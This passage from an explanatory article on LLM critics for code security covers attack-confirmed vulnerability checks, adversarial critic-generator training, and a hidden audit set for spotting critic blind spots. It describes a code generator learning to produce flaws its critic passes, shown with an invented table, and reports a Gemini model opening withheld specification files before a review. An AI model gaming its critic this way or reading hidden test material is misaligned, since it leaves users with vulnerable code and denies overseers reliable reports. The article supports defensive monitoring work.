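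The hints also led the judges to miss other problems. With hints, they reported only about 45 to 70% of the problems they had found without them. A builder should therefore run the critic without hints first, then give it the analyzer's findings in a separate session and keep both sets of results. This takes more computing time, and more findings usually mean more false alarms.

### Testing the critic's claims by attack

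Running an attack on a program adds information about how it behaves. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 1,355 Python samples from security datasets and kept the 654 in which the analyzers Bandit and Semgrep found nothing. GPT-5.4-nano flagged possible vulnerabilities in 235 of these samples. A second agent, based on the same model, then wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. The attacks fully or partly confirmed a vulnerability in 95 samples, or 14.5% of the 654.

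The other 140 suspected files may have been false alarms, or the agent may have failed to build a working attack. The 95 confirmations also need some caution, because the agent both wrote the test and judged the result. Several involved weak random numbers or weak password hashing, which are hard to prove by running a program once.

The most important files for shared blind spots are the 419 in which GPT-5.4-nano suspected nothing, and nobody attacked them. When the critic decides what to attack, an attack can refute its false claims but can't reveal the flaws it missed.

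*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this division of work into training. A critic reads a program and proposes one test that the program will probably fail, and an outside validator checks the proposal. If the program fails the test, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0; otherwise, the generator receives 1 and the critic 0. For the download function, the critic could propose a request for `../../etc/passwd`, and the validator would check whether the server returned a planted file.

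The critic gains nothing from an invented problem, and the generator cannot earn a reward by looking safe if the proposed attack works. Formally, training looks for a generator that does well on the worst test the critic can propose:

max over generators, min over critics, of the expected result R(s, a, c)

Here s is the task, a is the program, c is the proposed test, and R is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. This objective matches the goal of passing every possible test only if the critic can find the worst one. A critic that never tests for path traversal leaves that flaw in place and rewards the generator for code that contains it.

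Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary correctness, not security. Their method raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder from 50.8 to 53.2. A rival method that ran all available tests on every program reached 52.3 and needed about 40 times as many test runs.

Continuing to train the critic seems to help. With a fixed critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while with a critic trained alongside the generator, it stayed above 39%. The share can also fall because the generator makes fewer errors, but the generator paired with the fixed critic ended up slightly worse. It solved 92.1% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 93.3% for the generator whose critic kept training, a difference of only two tasks.

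The validator has to be reliable. In a separate experiment on writing biographies, Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, and the trained generator became slightly less accurate than the untrained one. The generator and the critic started from the same model, so the method does not guarantee that the critic will think of different problems. A builder could add attacks from security experts, past incidents or a different model.

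A failed attack is weak evidence that code is safe. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that the most valuable vulnerabilities often lie behind rare combinations of conditions, and that an attacker can spend far longer on one program than its defender did. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that about half of a sample of published vulnerability reports lacked a working exploit, so the absence of one does not make a claim false. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) runs an attack where possible and otherwise records which conditions remain unresolved. A training system could neither reward nor penalize the critic in these unresolved cases.

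### Tracking misses on a hidden set

None of these remedies guarantees independence, so a builder needs a way to notice when the critic starts to fail. Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key withheld from both the judge and the training process. A builder can do the same for code with a hidden set of tasks that come with attacks that can confirm flaws.

The set has to include new code from the current generator, because a fixed collection of flawed programs can show whether the critic has changed but not whether the generator has learned to write flaws the critic misses. In Zhou's experiment, even the original, unchanged judge missed more of the wrong answers written after training than of those written before it.

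In this invented example, the generator writes 1,000 programs for the hidden tasks before training and another 1,000 afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the critic passes | 650 | 866 |
| Programs with a confirmed flaw | 300 | 280 |
| Flawed programs the critic passes | 90 | 182 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 65% |
| Flawed share of the passed programs | 14% | 21% |

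The critic's pass rate suggests a large improvement, but the generator writes almost as many flaws as before. Anyone who relies on the critic would now receive more vulnerable code. A practical audit could work like this:

1. Collect tasks that gave rise to real flaws, and write attacks that confirm those flaws. Include flaws that came from users, incidents and outside testers. If the critic chooses the examples, the set will leave out its blind spots.
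2. Test the attacks on known safe and unsafe programs. Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs for this purpose, and the hidden tests caught 15. Two of the hidden tests also demanded something that the task had never requested, so each test needs a stated reason.
3. Keep the tasks, attacks and results out of training, prompt design and the choice of threshold. Store them where the models cannot read them. In one of Zietsman's trials, Gemini opened the specification files on the computer before reviewing the code.
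4. Before each new version of the generator or critic goes into use, have the generator solve the hidden tasks again. Attack the programs, then run the critic on all of them, including the safe ones. Also run the critic on a fixed set of older flaws, to separate changes in the critic from changes in the generator.
5. Record the miss and false-alarm rates for each type of flaw. With 300 flaws and a miss rate of 30%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. With 30 flaws of one type, it extends about 16, so a small change in one type may be chance.
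6. If misses rise clearly, stop using the critic's score as a reward and have a person read the missed programs. The cause may be a misleading comment, an absent rule or a flaw that the critic never considers, and each needs a different repair.
7. Once a task has helped to repair the critic, move it to the training data and replace it with a new one. Rerun newly discovered attacks on older programs labelled safe, because some of those labels will turn out to be wrong.
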